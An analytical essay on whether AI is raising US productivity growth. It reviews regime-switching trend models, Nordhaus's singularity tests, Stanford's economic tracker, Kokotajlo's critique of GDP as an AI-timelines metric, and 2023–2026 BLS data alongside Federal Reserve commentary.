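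A similar model did less well on the same episode. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) used data up to 1997 to estimate the probability of a fast regime, once from labour productivity and once from TFP. Both probabilities were rising, but neither confirmed a boom. The calculation used today's revised figures, so an economist working in 1997 would have been even less certain. This result is compatible with the Kahn–Rich estimates, which also became clear only in 1998 and 1999.

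The slowdown around 2005 is a better test, because Kahn and Rich were already publishing estimates when it happened. The Cleveland Fed's reconstruction, again using each August's data, shows a distinct change in 2006 and a clear one in 2007. People who followed the model at the time found the results more confusing.

| Data available in | Estimate | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2005 to mid-2006 | Growing risk of a slow trend | Weak growth in real pay |
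| November 2006 | Under 5% chance of a slow trend | Upward revision to pay |
| August 2007 | High chance of a slow trend since 2004 | Downward revision to the previous three years |
| June 2011 | About 40% chance of a slow trend | Strong productivity growth in 2009 |
| August 2011 | About 90% chance of a slow trend | Two quarters of falling productivity and more downward revisions |
| November 2024 | 41% chance of a fast trend | Upward revisions to all three series |

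In November 2006, Kahn and Rich called the previous year's warning a "false alarm" and put trend growth at nearly 3 percent. Current dating puts the start of the slow period one or two years before that November, so the warning was right. The August snapshots do not include this reversal, so the model's record looks smoother than it was.

The recession then made the trend harder to identify. Figures available at the time showed output per hour growing by more than 6 percent in 2009, and the estimates shifted between a fast trend and a slow one. Kahn and Rich (2011) report in *The Productivity Slowdown Reaffirmed* that the slow trend became very likely again only in August 2011. A lasting conclusion therefore came six or seven years after the slowdown began.

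Revised data contributed to most of the big changes in the table. In autumn 2024, for example, statisticians raised their estimates of average annual growth since late 2019 by 0.21 percentage points for productivity, 0.28 for consumption and 0.35 for pay. Before that revision, the model had put the economy in the slow state despite 3.6 percent productivity growth over the last three quarters of 2023. A better statistical method can't remove the part of the delay that comes from waiting for accurate data.

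The claim that the model detects a new trend within two years therefore rests on two episodes. Kahn and Rich reconstructed the first after they knew how it had ended, and detection took longer than two years in the second if reversals count. Two years is a reasonable minimum for detecting a change as large as those, especially if a recession intervenes.

### Forecasters who kept expecting a recovery

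Professional forecasters had an even harder time, and as a group they kept predicting too much output growth after 2009. They had to judge how much of the weak growth was temporary, and the economy was still far enough below its old path that a strong rebound always seemed possible. Kahn and Rich avoided some of this error by forecasting in 2011 that productivity would grow by less than 2 percent a year over the next five years. They recognised that the trend had fallen but underestimated how far, putting the growth rate of potential GDP at about 2.5 percent. Actual GDP grew by only about 2.1 percent a year from mid-2009 to mid-2016, even though falling unemployment was adding to growth.

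Repeated forecast errors in the same direction are a sign that the trend has changed. If forecasters knew the trend and their annual errors were independent and equally likely to be high or low, the chance of over-predicting growth six years in a row would be 1 in 64. Forecasters who keep over-predicting should therefore lower their estimate of the trend well before the sixth year. But the errors can also come from other repeated surprises, such as government spending cuts or weak growth abroad.

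*Missing productivity*, a commentator's newsletter, argues that the pattern reverses in good times. In its account, economists under-predict growth during a productivity boom, wait for unmistakable evidence, and then over-predict growth after the boom has passed. The evidence is a correlation between forecast errors and the dollar's exchange rate, which could have other causes, but the account fits the late 1990s and the years after 2009. If AI is raising trend growth, there should be several years of unexpectedly strong growth before most forecasters accept the change. The surprises would have to be in productivity, because immigration or data-centre construction could also push GDP above forecasts.

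### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

Economists can also look for signs of the explosive growth that some models of full automation predict. Nordhaus, a Yale economist who later won a Nobel prize, proposed a set of tests for it in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), which appeared in a journal in 2021. He defined a singularity as a point after which rapid improvement in computing and AI makes the whole economy accelerate, and he took growth of 20 percent a year as the threshold.

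Fast progress in computing isn't enough to cause an acceleration in growth. Nordhaus calculated that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53 percent a year from 1940 to 2012, and growth didn't explode. If firms can easily use computing in place of labour and materials, they will use more and more of the input that is improving fastest, and growth will speed up. Otherwise, the slowest-improving inputs will eventually hold growth back. Growth also depends on whether consumers shift their spending towards products that are getting cheaper.

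Nordhaus derived one test from consumer demand and six from production, and applied them to US data.

| What should happen near a singularity | What had happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spending shifts towards industries with fast productivity growth | No such shift | Negative |
| Productivity growth speeds up | It slowed | Negative |
| Capital receives a rising share of income | Up by almost 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Positive |
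| Capital goods get cheaper relative to wages at an increasing rate | Down 1.5% a year in the 1990s, then 0.5% a year | Negative |
| Capital grows much faster than output | It grew slightly more slowly | Negative |
| Information makes up a rising share of capital | Intellectual property rose from 2.8% in 1960 to 6.4% in 2012 | Positive |
| Wages grow faster | Growth fell from 2.0% a year in the 1990s to 1.1% | Negative |

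Five of the seven tests were negative, so Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near. He then used the two positive tests to estimate how far away it was. In his model, growth passes 20 percent a year at about the time capital's share of income reaches 80 percent. At the recent pace, that would happen around 2100, give or take 20 years. Using information capital instead, he estimated a wait of more than a century. He also warned that the rise in capital's share might partly reflect housing or measurement error.

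The dates are much less reliable than the tests. Nordhaus calculated them by assuming that past rates of change would continue, but a singularity is by definition a change in those rates. If information makes up 5 percent of capital and its share rises by 0.1 percentage points a year, the share will take 750 years to reach 80 percent. If the ratio of information capital to other capital grows by 10 percent a year, the share will take only about 45 years to reach 80 percent, even though it will rise by less than half a percentage point in the first year.

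The financial crisis also affects the negative results, because Nordhaus's last period for wages and capital prices runs from 2000 to 2012 or 2013 and so includes the Great Recession and the start of the weak recovery. Either a banking crisis or disappointing technology would have made wage growth look poor in those years. The tests were good evidence that the economy wasn't accelerating, but they provided little evidence about whether it would have accelerated without the crisis.

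A commenter in *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, thought that economic arguments like these justified putting the probability of a singularity by 2100 below 50 percent. The commenter still saw a meaningful chance of one soon, and noted that the tests use a small amount of fairly short-term data. Both points seem fair. Slow growth in one decade is evidence against explosive growth in the next, but a new technology can arrive in between.

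### Stanford's Takeoff Tracker

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) began regularly publishing a set of economic indicators for AI in June 2026. One part, the Transformation Tracker (first called the Takeoff Tracker), updates Nordhaus's approach and follows twelve US indicators that should rise if AI is leading to explosive growth.

It retains three of Nordhaus's ideas: faster productivity growth, a rising capital share and a rising share of information capital. The lab dropped the ratio of capital to output because its economists disagree with Nordhaus about which way it would move. They think the ratio might rise at first, as firms build machines before they can automate much work, but fall once each machine produces more. The ratio is of little use as a test unless economists agree beforehand which direction would indicate an acceleration.

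The lab added interest rates, energy use and the share of spending on a product that goes to owners of capital across its whole supply chain. For electronics, this share should approach 100 percent if machines can build more machines without human help. Interest rates should rise because people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and because more productive capital earns higher returns.

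Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) explains how the lab classifies each indicator:

1. It fits a straight-line trend to the data from the start of the sample, usually 1997, to 2019. It also estimates how long departures from the trend tend to last. For shares, it first takes the logarithm of share/(1 − share), so that a share can't pass 100 percent.
2. It simulates many artificial histories with the same trend and noise, then refits the trend to each one. This allows for the chance that the original estimate was wrong.
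3. For each refitted trend, it takes the value in 2010 and holds it flat. It then simulates the values that the indicator might take after 2019 around this flat line.
4. It compares a one-year average of the actual data with one-year averages of the simulated values. The result counts as mild evidence of a transformation from the 80th percentile and as strong evidence from the 95th. At or below the 20th percentile, it counts as contradictory evidence.

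Because the tracker uses a flat line as its baseline, it can classify a steady rise as "strong evidence" of an acceleration. Suppose an indicator has risen by 0.3 points a year since 1997 and its one-year average normally varies with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If it continues on that path, by 2026 it will be 4.8 points above its 2010 level. That is more than three standard deviations, which is enough to count as strong evidence.

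The lab chose this deliberately, because it wants to count a trend that continues as evidence. That is defensible, since a transformation could begin with trends already under way. But readers who take "strong evidence" to mean a break from the past will misunderstand it.

### How the boom and the slump affect the readings

The productivity growth sample starts in the middle of the IT boom and ends after a decade of slow growth. Suppose productivity had grown by 2.9 percent a year from 1997 to 2005 and by 1.5 percent a year from 2006 to 2019. A straight line fitted to these figures slopes downwards and passes through about 1.9 percent in 2010. If the lab extended that line, it would predict growth of only 0.5 percent in 2026, and even ordinary growth would look like an acceleration. Holding the line flat avoids this mistake.

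It also makes the test strict. If quarterly growth has a standard deviation of 3 points, a one-year average has one of 1.5. If we ignore uncertainty about the trend, growth has to reach about 3.1 percent to count as mild evidence of an acceleration and 4.3 percent to count as strong evidence. If AI raised growth from 1.5 to 2.5 percent, a typical year would fall near the 66th percentile, a neutral reading. Growth of 3.0 percent, a full return to the boom's rate, would reach only the 77th.

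With a sample that began in 2006, the line would be at 1.5 percent and the threshold for mild evidence at about 2.8, so the same 3.0 percent growth would count as mild evidence. Which sample is better depends on why growth slowed. If the IT boom was temporary, including it makes a modest effect of AI too hard to detect. If the crisis temporarily reduced growth, the slow years make the line too low, and some of the eventual recovery could look like an effect of AI. The tracker can't be used to tell which explanation is right, but growth of 10 percent would be clear with either sample.

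Other indicators have a similar problem. The share of information-processing equipment in business equipment fell from 2000 to 2015 and has since risen to levels last seen in the early 2000s. This counts as mild evidence of a transformation, although productivity growth slowed after the share was first at that level. Real interest rates were unusually low for much of the decade after the crisis, so a return towards older levels can also look like evidence of a transformation, whatever the cause.

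### The latest readings

As of May 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) rated seven indicators as neutral, three as showing mild evidence and two as showing strong evidence. The July 1 update moved one indicator from neutral to mild.

| Reading in July 2026 | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong evidence | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business capital |
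| Mild evidence | Real interest rates; information equipment as a share of equipment; software as a share of software and research; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, labour productivity and TFP; capital's share along the supply chain for electronics, and the highest such share in any sector; total energy use |

The real interest rate was the indicator that moved. The original version of *Tracking the economic singularity* had classified it as neutral. The lab sees no decisive evidence of a transformation.

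Six of the twelve indicators now have a mild or strong reading. If nothing had changed and each indicator had a 20 percent chance of reaching the 80th percentile, about 2.4 would do so at any time. If the indicators were also independent, the probability of at least six doing so would be about 2 percent. But both strong readings come from long-running upward trends, which almost automatically count as evidence when compared with the flat line. Without those two, four of ten indicators are elevated, and the probability of at least four by chance is about 12 percent. The true probability is probably higher because several indicators overlap. For example, more software spending affects more than one of them.

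Which measures are elevated matters more than how many. The elevated ones mostly concern what firms are investing in and who receives the income, while all three measures of growth are neutral. The supply-chain measure for electronics is also neutral, having been flat or slightly falling. It is the best check on whether machines are beginning to build more machines, and it shows no sign of that yet.

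The Federal Reserve (2026) recommends watching for the same progression, from growth led by AI investment to wider effects on jobs and productivity. It notes that financial markets have reacted strongly to news about AI, while output and employment data show limited signs of a broad transformation. The San Francisco Fed found an intermediate stage in the 1990s, when labour productivity began to outpace TFP in mid-1996 as firms invested heavily. It estimated the probability of a fast regime in late 2025 at 57 percent based on labour productivity but only 21 percent based on TFP.

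### Could the important changes come before GDP moves?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, objects to using economic growth as the main measure of AI progress. Many people in the field define milestones by growth. Ajeya Cotra, for example, has described transformative AI as software that could make the world economy grow ten times as fast. Paul Christiano has defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles within four years before it first doubles within one year. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19 percent a year.

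Kokotajlo argues in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that people worried about AI should care more about a "point of no return", when humanity loses most of its ability to reduce the risks, than about GDP. Faster growth and a point of no return would both result from more capable AI, but they might require different abilities and take different amounts of time, so there is no particular reason for them to happen together.

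AI could cause a decisive event while GDP is still growing at its usual rate. To speed up the whole economy, AI has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces, and firms have to design products, build factories and overcome established competitors. A system that costs a million dollars a day to run would be too expensive for most jobs, but it might still give a political faction a decisive advantage. Governments could also keep their best systems secret, or AI could make public debate so unreliable that people stopped responding sensibly to its dangers.

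Kokotajlo offers European colonial expansion as a precedent. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output didn't really accelerate until around 1850. Someone who watched only economic growth would have missed this shift in power. The comparison is loose, as Kokotajlo acknowledges, because conquest by states differs in many ways from losing control of a technology.

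One objection is that AI has far more ways to be useful than to cause a catastrophe, so some extra growth should come before a catastrophe. Kokotajlo replies that noticeably faster growth might require automating, say, 30 percent of the tasks people do, and by then AI might already have at least one of the dangerous abilities. This is plausible but depends heavily on the order in which AI gains abilities. Kokotajlo claims only that a point of no return could come before growth speeds up, and accepts that it might come years after.

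The weaker claim, that growth data lag behind AI's abilities, is well supported. Stanford's three growth measures were still neutral in mid-2026, after several years of very rapid progress in AI. Computers likewise spread for about two decades before productivity growth picked up in the 1990s. People who want early warning of dangerous abilities should therefore test AI systems directly.

Kokotajlo suggests the market value of leading AI projects as a better economic measure. Investors can respond to an expected change years before it affects output, but they can also be wrong, as many were about internet companies in 2000. Kahn and Rich's experience with share prices suggests that this signal would give many false alarms.

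Growth data are still useful for testing economic claims. A forecast that AI will produce 10 percent growth by a certain year fails if growth is still 2 percent when that year ends. Low growth also limits how much AI can have added to measured output so far, but not what AI will be able to do next year. If growth reached 10 percent for two or three quarters outside a recovery, arguments about baselines would matter little.

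Comparisons within the economy may reveal smaller effects sooner, because they don't require a forecast of what the whole economy would have done without AI. The Stanford lab follows employment at 25,000 firms and groups jobs by how much of the work AI could do. Since November 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 has fallen by 3.8 percent a year in the most exposed jobs and risen by 2.0 percent a year in the least exposed. Across all ages, employment has risen by 1.1 percent a year in the most exposed jobs and by 2.0 percent a year in the least exposed.

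AI may not have caused this large gap among young workers. The lab cites other research that found exposure to remote work could explain a similar fall in junior hiring, and that in Denmark the pattern was unrelated to whether firms encouraged the use of AI. The gap also doesn't show that productivity rose. Having fewer junior workers raises a firm's output per hour only if its output falls by a smaller percentage than its hours worked, so these comparisons need data on the same firms' output.

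## Reading the productivity figures of 2023 to 2026

On 5 November 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) estimated that US labour productivity had grown at an annualised rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter. Output in the nonfarm business sector rose by 3.7 percent and hours worked by 0.1 percent, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Productivity grew by 2.1 percent over the four quarters to the third quarter of 2026. It has grown by 2.2 percent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 percent a year in 2007–2019.

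The yearly figure of 2.1 percent is a better guide than the 3.6 percent figure because it averages out some of the noise. The choice affects whether the data support optimists or sceptics, since 3.6 percent is faster than the boom around 2000 and 2.1 percent is about the postwar average. Even so, four quarters are far too few to identify a trend.

BLS will probably raise its estimate of third-quarter productivity growth, because it bases its output figures on GDP data that have been revised up. On 25 November the Bureau of Economic Analysis raised its estimate of third-quarter GDP growth from 3.4 to 4.3 percent in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The new productivity estimate may take a while, since the calendar in McBride's *Economic Weekly December 4, 2026* (2026) lists no productivity release for the week of 7 December. If hours don't change, third-quarter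 productivity growth would be about 4.5 percent if the extra GDP growth was spread evenly across the economy, or about 4.8 percent if it all came from nonfarm businesses, which produce 76 percent of GDP. Productivity growth over the year would then be 2.3 or 2.4 percent.

Lower estimated inflation, not higher spending by firms, accounts for 0.3 points of this revision. The other 0.6 points come from an upward revision to nominal GDP growth. The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026) attributes the upward revision in investment mainly to new BLS figures for software prices. Byrne and colleagues also had to rely most on judgement for software when they corrected the official prices for the years before 2014.

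AI makes software prices harder to measure. Carollo and colleagues report that software prices have risen, perhaps partly because products now include AI features. If statisticians miss the value of those features, they record the higher prices as inflation instead of extra output.

### The starting year

The annual figures below come from BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (March 2026), except the 2025 growth rates, which come from BLS's August release.

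| Year | Growth in output per hour, percent | Growth in hours worked, percent |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2.1 | 5.4 |
| 2022 | −1.5 | 4.0 |
| 2023 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| 2025 | 2.1 | 0.4 |

Productivity grew by an average of 1.5 percent over all five years, the same rate as in the long slump, and by 2.4 percent over the last three.

The pandemic explains most of the difference. The published figures imply that productivity was about 4 percent higher on average in 2020 than in the last quarter of 2019. Restaurants, hotels and shops had laid off many workers whose output per hour is low in dollar terms, which raised the average of those still working. The average fell as these workers returned. Growth measured from 2020 therefore starts at the top of this swing, while growth measured from 2022 starts near the bottom. The 2.2 percent annual average is the fairest of the three because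 it starts at the end of 2019 and so includes both the rise and the fall.

The gap between 2.2 and 1.5 percent growth is also less certain than it looks. If quarterly growth has a standard deviation of 3 points, the average over 27 quarters has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the gap is only 1.2 standard errors, and growth during the pandemic was more volatile than usual. If the gap is real, it has already made output per hour nearly 5 percent higher than it would be at the old growth rate.

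The gains are not in manufacturing, where productivity grew by only 0.5 percent a year from the end of 2019 to mid-2026. Output per hour at nonfinancial corporations, which produce about half of GDP, rose by 2.9 percent in 2025, according to BLS. That figure is better evidence of a pickup than the one for the whole nonfarm sector.

### Brynjolfsson's claim after the revisions

In February 2026, Erik Brynjolfsson based his argument on two figures that later data have tested. BLS had cut its count of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, and Brynjolfsson put fourth-quarter GDP growth at 3.7 percent. Strong output from fewer workers than first reported implied productivity growth of about 2.7 percent for 2025, nearly twice the previous decade's average of 1.4 percent.

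The jobs figure was the more reliable input. The revision removed 403,000 jobs, about 0.25 percent of the roughly 159 million on US payrolls, which alone would add about 0.25 percentage points to productivity growth. The effect on the official figures was larger because BLS lowered its estimates of hours worked for every quarter from spring 2024 to autumn 2025. In January, BLS estimated that productivity had grown 1.9 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2025. By August, it had raised that estimate to 2.5 percent.

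The estimate that GDP grew at an annualised rate of 3.7 percent in the fourth quarter proved too high. BLS first calculated that nonfarm business output had grown at a rate of 2.6 percent, then cut this to 1.3 percent. The rest of the economy, about a quarter of the total, is mostly government, nonprofit institutions and households. For GDP to have grown by 3.7 percent, that part would have had to grow at a rate of about 11 percent, even though much of the federal government was shut down for half of the period.

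| Productivity growth, percent | BLS, March 2026 | BLS, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025, annualised | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 to fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| Annual average, 2024 to 2025 | 2.2 | 2.1 |

Of the two lower rows in the table, one compares the fourth quarter of 2025 with that of 2024, and the other compares the averages for the two years. Productivity fell at a rate of 0.9 percent in the first quarter of 2025, then rose at rates of 4.2 and 5.2 percent in the next two. The fourth-quarter comparison includes those gains in full, while the 2025 average includes them only for the part of the year after they occurred, so the rest will raise the average for 2026. Brynjolfsson used jobs added in the course of the year, so his 2.7 percent seems better compared with the fourth-quarter figure than with the annual average of 2.1 percent. On the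 fourth-quarter measure, his estimate was almost exactly right in March and 0.2 points too high by August.

The evidence that AI caused that growth is much weaker. Growth in a single year has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so 2.5 percent is less than one standard error above the old average. Measured by annual averages, productivity also grew faster in 2024 than in 2025, although fewer firms were using AI in 2024. A rise caused by AI should get larger as AI spreads, unless something else slowed growth at the same time.

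Figures for 2026 have been no steadier. Quartz (2026) reported in June that the estimate of first-quarter GDP growth had dropped from 2.0 to 1.6 percent, and McBride now gives 2.5 percent. In August, BLS raised its estimate of productivity growth for the same quarter from 0.3 to 0.8 percent, and in November it raised its second-quarter estimate from 1.4 to 2.1 percent. Anyone who wrote in June that the acceleration was over would have been relying on figures as subject to revision as the ones Brynjolfsson used.

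### Two probabilities from one model

The San Francisco Fed used a regime-switching model to estimate the probability that productivity was on a fast trend in the fourth quarter of 2025. The estimate was 57 percent based on labour productivity, but only 21 percent based on TFP. For much of the past fifty years, the two measures had produced similar estimates.

Labour productivity and TFP differ now because firms have been adding capital quickly, which raises only labour productivity. The San Francisco Fed links this to the boom in AI investment, and thinks workers have better tools but broader efficiency gains have yet to arrive. Its TFP series also removes the effect of changes in how hard firms use their staff and machines. If a short-staffed warehouse gets more done because everyone works faster, labour productivity rises but the adjusted TFP figure does not.

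The 57 percent depends on the probability the model starts with, as a simple calculation illustrates. Labour productivity in the business sector, which the San Francisco Fed studied, grew at an average annual rate of 2.8 percent over the twelve quarters of 2023 to 2025. If the only possible trends are 1.3 and 3.0 percent, and quarterly growth varies around the trend with a standard deviation of 3 points, those quarters multiply the odds of a fast trend by about four. Someone who started with a 25 percent probability of a fast trend would now be at 57 percent, while someone who started with 5 percent would be at only 18.

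The San Francisco Fed takes some encouragement from what the model showed when run on data to 1997. Both probabilities were rising then too, and the one based on labour productivity was also the higher. The 1990s boom looks more obvious in the Fed's full-sample estimates because they also use later data.

This comparison uses one episode, chosen because it turned into a boom. To judge how informative a mixed signal is, we would need to find every time the model gave one and count how many were followed by lasting fast growth. Productivity also surged in 2009, and the Kahn–Rich model did not go back to indicating a slow trend until 2011.

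The San Francisco Fed's May estimate stops at the end of 2025. Growth in the next three quarters of 0.8, 2.1 and 3.6 percent averages almost 2.2 percent. That is about halfway between the slow and fast rates in the simple calculation, so it would leave the probability unchanged. If the third-quarter figure rises to 4.5 percent, the average becomes about 2.5 percent, which slightly favours the fast trend.

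### Five possible causes

Economists have proposed at least five causes for the pickup in productivity growth, and several could be acting at once. The causes differ in when their effects should have started and in whether they should raise TFP as well as labour productivity.

| Cause | When it should appear | Effect on TFP |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI | As use spreads, mostly after 2023 | Up, perhaps after a dip |
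| Data centre investment | From 2023 | Little |
| Reorganisation during the pandemic | 2020 to about 2023 | Up, then back to normal growth |
| Weak hiring | From 2023 or 2024 | Little |
| Recovery from the post-crisis slump | During the 2010s | Up for some years |

*The use of AI.* Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board find small effects on national productivity so far. Adoption is growing fast, but most firms use AI only lightly or not at all. They attribute the pickup mostly to factors that predate the spread of generative AI. The quarterly figures fit this. Business-sector productivity grew at rates of 3.5, 5.0 and 4.0 percent in the last three quarters of 2023, within about a year of ChatGPT's release and before many firms could have reorganised their work around it.

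The Fed paper appeared in November 2026, but most of its analysis dates from June. Timing can show only that AI didn't start the pickup, just as it shows only that the financial crisis didn't start the slowdown. Whatever lifted productivity in 2023 may have faded since, and AI may now be behind the gains. AI could plausibly have had a large enough effect. If people who do a quarter of all work produced 8 percent more per hour with AI, national output per hour would be 2 percent higher. Spread over the three years to 2026, that is about 0.7 percentage points a year, the whole difference between the growth rate since 2019 and the one before it. Carollo and colleagues themselves expect large and persistent gains, and think most of the change in the labour market is still to come.

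Building a data centre adds to output but also takes hours of work, so construction alone need not raise output per hour by much. The larger effect comes afterwards, from the extra capital. Data centre investment fits the gap between labour productivity and TFP better than any other explanation. Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan (2026) likewise observe in *Monetary Policy during Technological Transformation* that AI investment has surged since late 2022 while TFP growth has stayed close to its historical average.

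Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan regard this as consistent with the early part of a productivity J-curve, when measured TFP dips before it rises. That may be what is happening, but TFP growth near its average is weak evidence of a dip, and we would also see it if AI had so far had no effect on efficiency. We will be able to tell the two explanations apart only if TFP growth picks up, and the J-curve doesn't give a date by which it must.

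Nonfarm hours hardly grew in 2024 and 2025, while the San Francisco Fed puts growth in the whole economy at about 2.5 percent a year over the past three years. Slower growth in hours can raise productivity growth without new technology, so these figures don't prove that firms no longer need workers. Suppose the capital stock grows by 2.5 percent a year and growth in hours drops from 1.5 to 0.3 percent. Growth in capital per hour then rises by 1.2 points, which adds 0.4 points to labour productivity growth and nothing to TFP growth. The boost lasts only until firms reduce their investment to match the slower growth in hours.

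Not hiring beginners has a similar effect. If new recruits would have worked 2 percent of all hours at half the usual output per hour, not hiring them raises average output per hour once, by about 1 percent, even though the firms have not become more efficient.

The reason for weak hiring also matters. Unemployment was only 4.0 percent in November 2026, so AI has not left a large pool of workers unemployed. Slow population growth and lower immigration probably explain much of the weakness in hours. A shortage of workers can also push firms to save labour, as some economists think it did in the late 1990s, and AI would be one way to do so. In that case, weak hiring and AI would be parts of the same explanation.

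*Reorganisation during the pandemic.* In 2020 and 2021 firms moved meetings and sales online, closed weak branches and learned to run with fewer staff. Such changes would raise the level of productivity over a few years, after which growth would return to its old rate. This explanation fits the early start of the pickup, but it does not explain as well the fast growth of mid-2025, five years after the first lockdowns. Lasting improvements in how firms operate should also have raised TFP more than they seem to have done.

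*Recovery from the slump.* A recovery would be about the right size, since making up a 5 percent loss of TFP over ten years would add about 0.7 points a year to labour productivity growth. But it would have started a decade late. TFP should also rise when firms adopt a backlog of unused technology, so modest TFP growth is evidence against this explanation at least as much as against AI.

So far, AI's effect on demand for data centres is more visible than its effect on the work people do. Capital and slow growth in hours therefore seem the most likely main causes. That conclusion depends heavily on TFP, which is what remains after economists have estimated everything else. If they overstate growth in capital, for instance because AI chips lose their usefulness faster than they assume, they understate growth in TFP.

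### Pay and spending as a cross-check

Kahn and Rich look for the same trend in pay and consumption as in productivity, but pay has recently grown much more slowly than consumption. Real hourly pay rose by only 1.0 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, less than half as fast as productivity. The Tribune reports that labour's share of output fell to 53.0 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947. According to The Rio Times, real consumer spending grew at a rate of 4.2 percent in the third quarter, when hours worked barely rose, though spending was little changed in October.

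In a model like Kahn and Rich's, weak pay lowers the estimated probability of a fast productivity trend. But in the Stanford tracker, a rising capital share counts as evidence for a transformation, since owners of machines should receive more of the income if machines do more of the work. A forecaster therefore has to decide what kind of acceleration to expect before interpreting the pay figures, because a repeat of the 1990s should raise wages, while a move toward full automation might not.

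Consumption is also doubtful evidence of faster productivity growth this time. Share prices have risen partly because investors expect AI to be profitable, and richer shareholders spend more. Strong spending may therefore reflect expectations of future productivity growth rather than growth that has already begun.

### How Federal Reserve officials read it

The Fed's policymakers have to make decisions before the figures are revised. If capacity is growing faster than before, they can allow faster growth in spending without causing inflation. If they assume this and are wrong, they repeat the Fed's mistake of the 1970s, when it overestimated capacity and contributed to high inflation.

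Philip Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair, expects new technology to raise the economy's capacity "substantially but gradually", but stresses that the size and timing are uncertain. For now he is more concerned with demand. Stocktwits' *Fed Vice Chair Says AI’s Trillion-Dollar Infrastructure Push Is Adding To Inflation* summarises a November 2026 speech in which he argued that data centre construction and rising share prices were already adding to inflation, most visibly through the cost of memory and logic chips. He thinks this pressure should ease as chip makers expand and AI lowers costs elsewhere.

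Fed chair Kevin Warsh has been more optimistic. In November 2025, before taking the job, he predicted in the Wall Street Journal that AI would raise productivity and hold inflation down. A year later he spoke at a Fed conference in San Francisco on AI, jobs and productivity. Brown (2026) reports in *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy* that technology executives there described major gains, and that the investor Marc Andreessen warned that regulation could limit AI's effect on the economy. Executives can know about gains inside their firms long before statisticians do. But technology companies are among the heaviest users of AI and many of them sell it, so their experience is a poor guide to the average firm.

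Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, pointed out in a February 2026 essay that economists recognised the productivity surge of the 1990s only when it was well under way. This is a reason to keep an open mind, but it doesn't help us decide whether a boom has started this time.

Recent inflation suggests that any supply AI has added hasn't yet been enough to keep up with demand. If capacity had been running ahead of spending, inflation should have been falling. Instead, consumer prices excluding food and energy rose by 3.3 percent over the year to October 2026, well above the Fed's 2 percent target for overall inflation, and McBride reports that most analysts expect the Fed to raise interest rates on 9 December.

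The gains may still come. In Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan's model, a promising technology raises inflation at first because firms start investing before they can produce more. The model also suggests that the Fed could fight this inflation aggressively without delaying adoption much. In support, they find that since early 2023 banks have increased their commitments of investment credit about 6 percent more to firms in industries that supply the AI buildout than to their other borrowers, even though those firms' loan rates rose by 0.4 percentage points more. This is more hopeful than Anzoategui and colleagues' finding that firms adopt technology considerably more slowly in a weak economy. But the loans went to suppliers of AI infrastructure during a boom, so they are weak evidence about whether an ordinary firm would keep paying to reorganise itself in a recession.

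### Whether the slow period is over

Trend growth in labour productivity is probably faster now than in 2007–2019. Average growth since 2019 is 0.7 percentage points higher, over a period that includes both halves of the pandemic swing, and revisions since early 2026 have on balance left that average unchanged. The evidence is far from conclusive, because the gap is little more than one standard error and the TFP data imply only a one-in-five chance of a fast trend. The new rate equals the postwar average and is still well below the 2.9 percent of the years around 2000.

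Even if productivity growth stayed at 2.2 percent for the next ten years, that alone wouldn't show that AI was responsible. The speed-up of the 1990s was twice as large and happened without AI. A slump can also end because its causes wear off, or because firms have fewer workers and give each one more equipment. And a forecaster who uses the postwar average as a baseline would see no acceleration to explain.

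If AI is raising productivity, TFP growth should rise, with the largest increases in the firms and industries that use AI most, after they start using it. If productivity growth came mainly from adding capital, it should weaken when data centre spending falls. If firms are learning to do more with the AI they already have, TFP should keep growing quickly even then, as it did after the technology crash of 2000.
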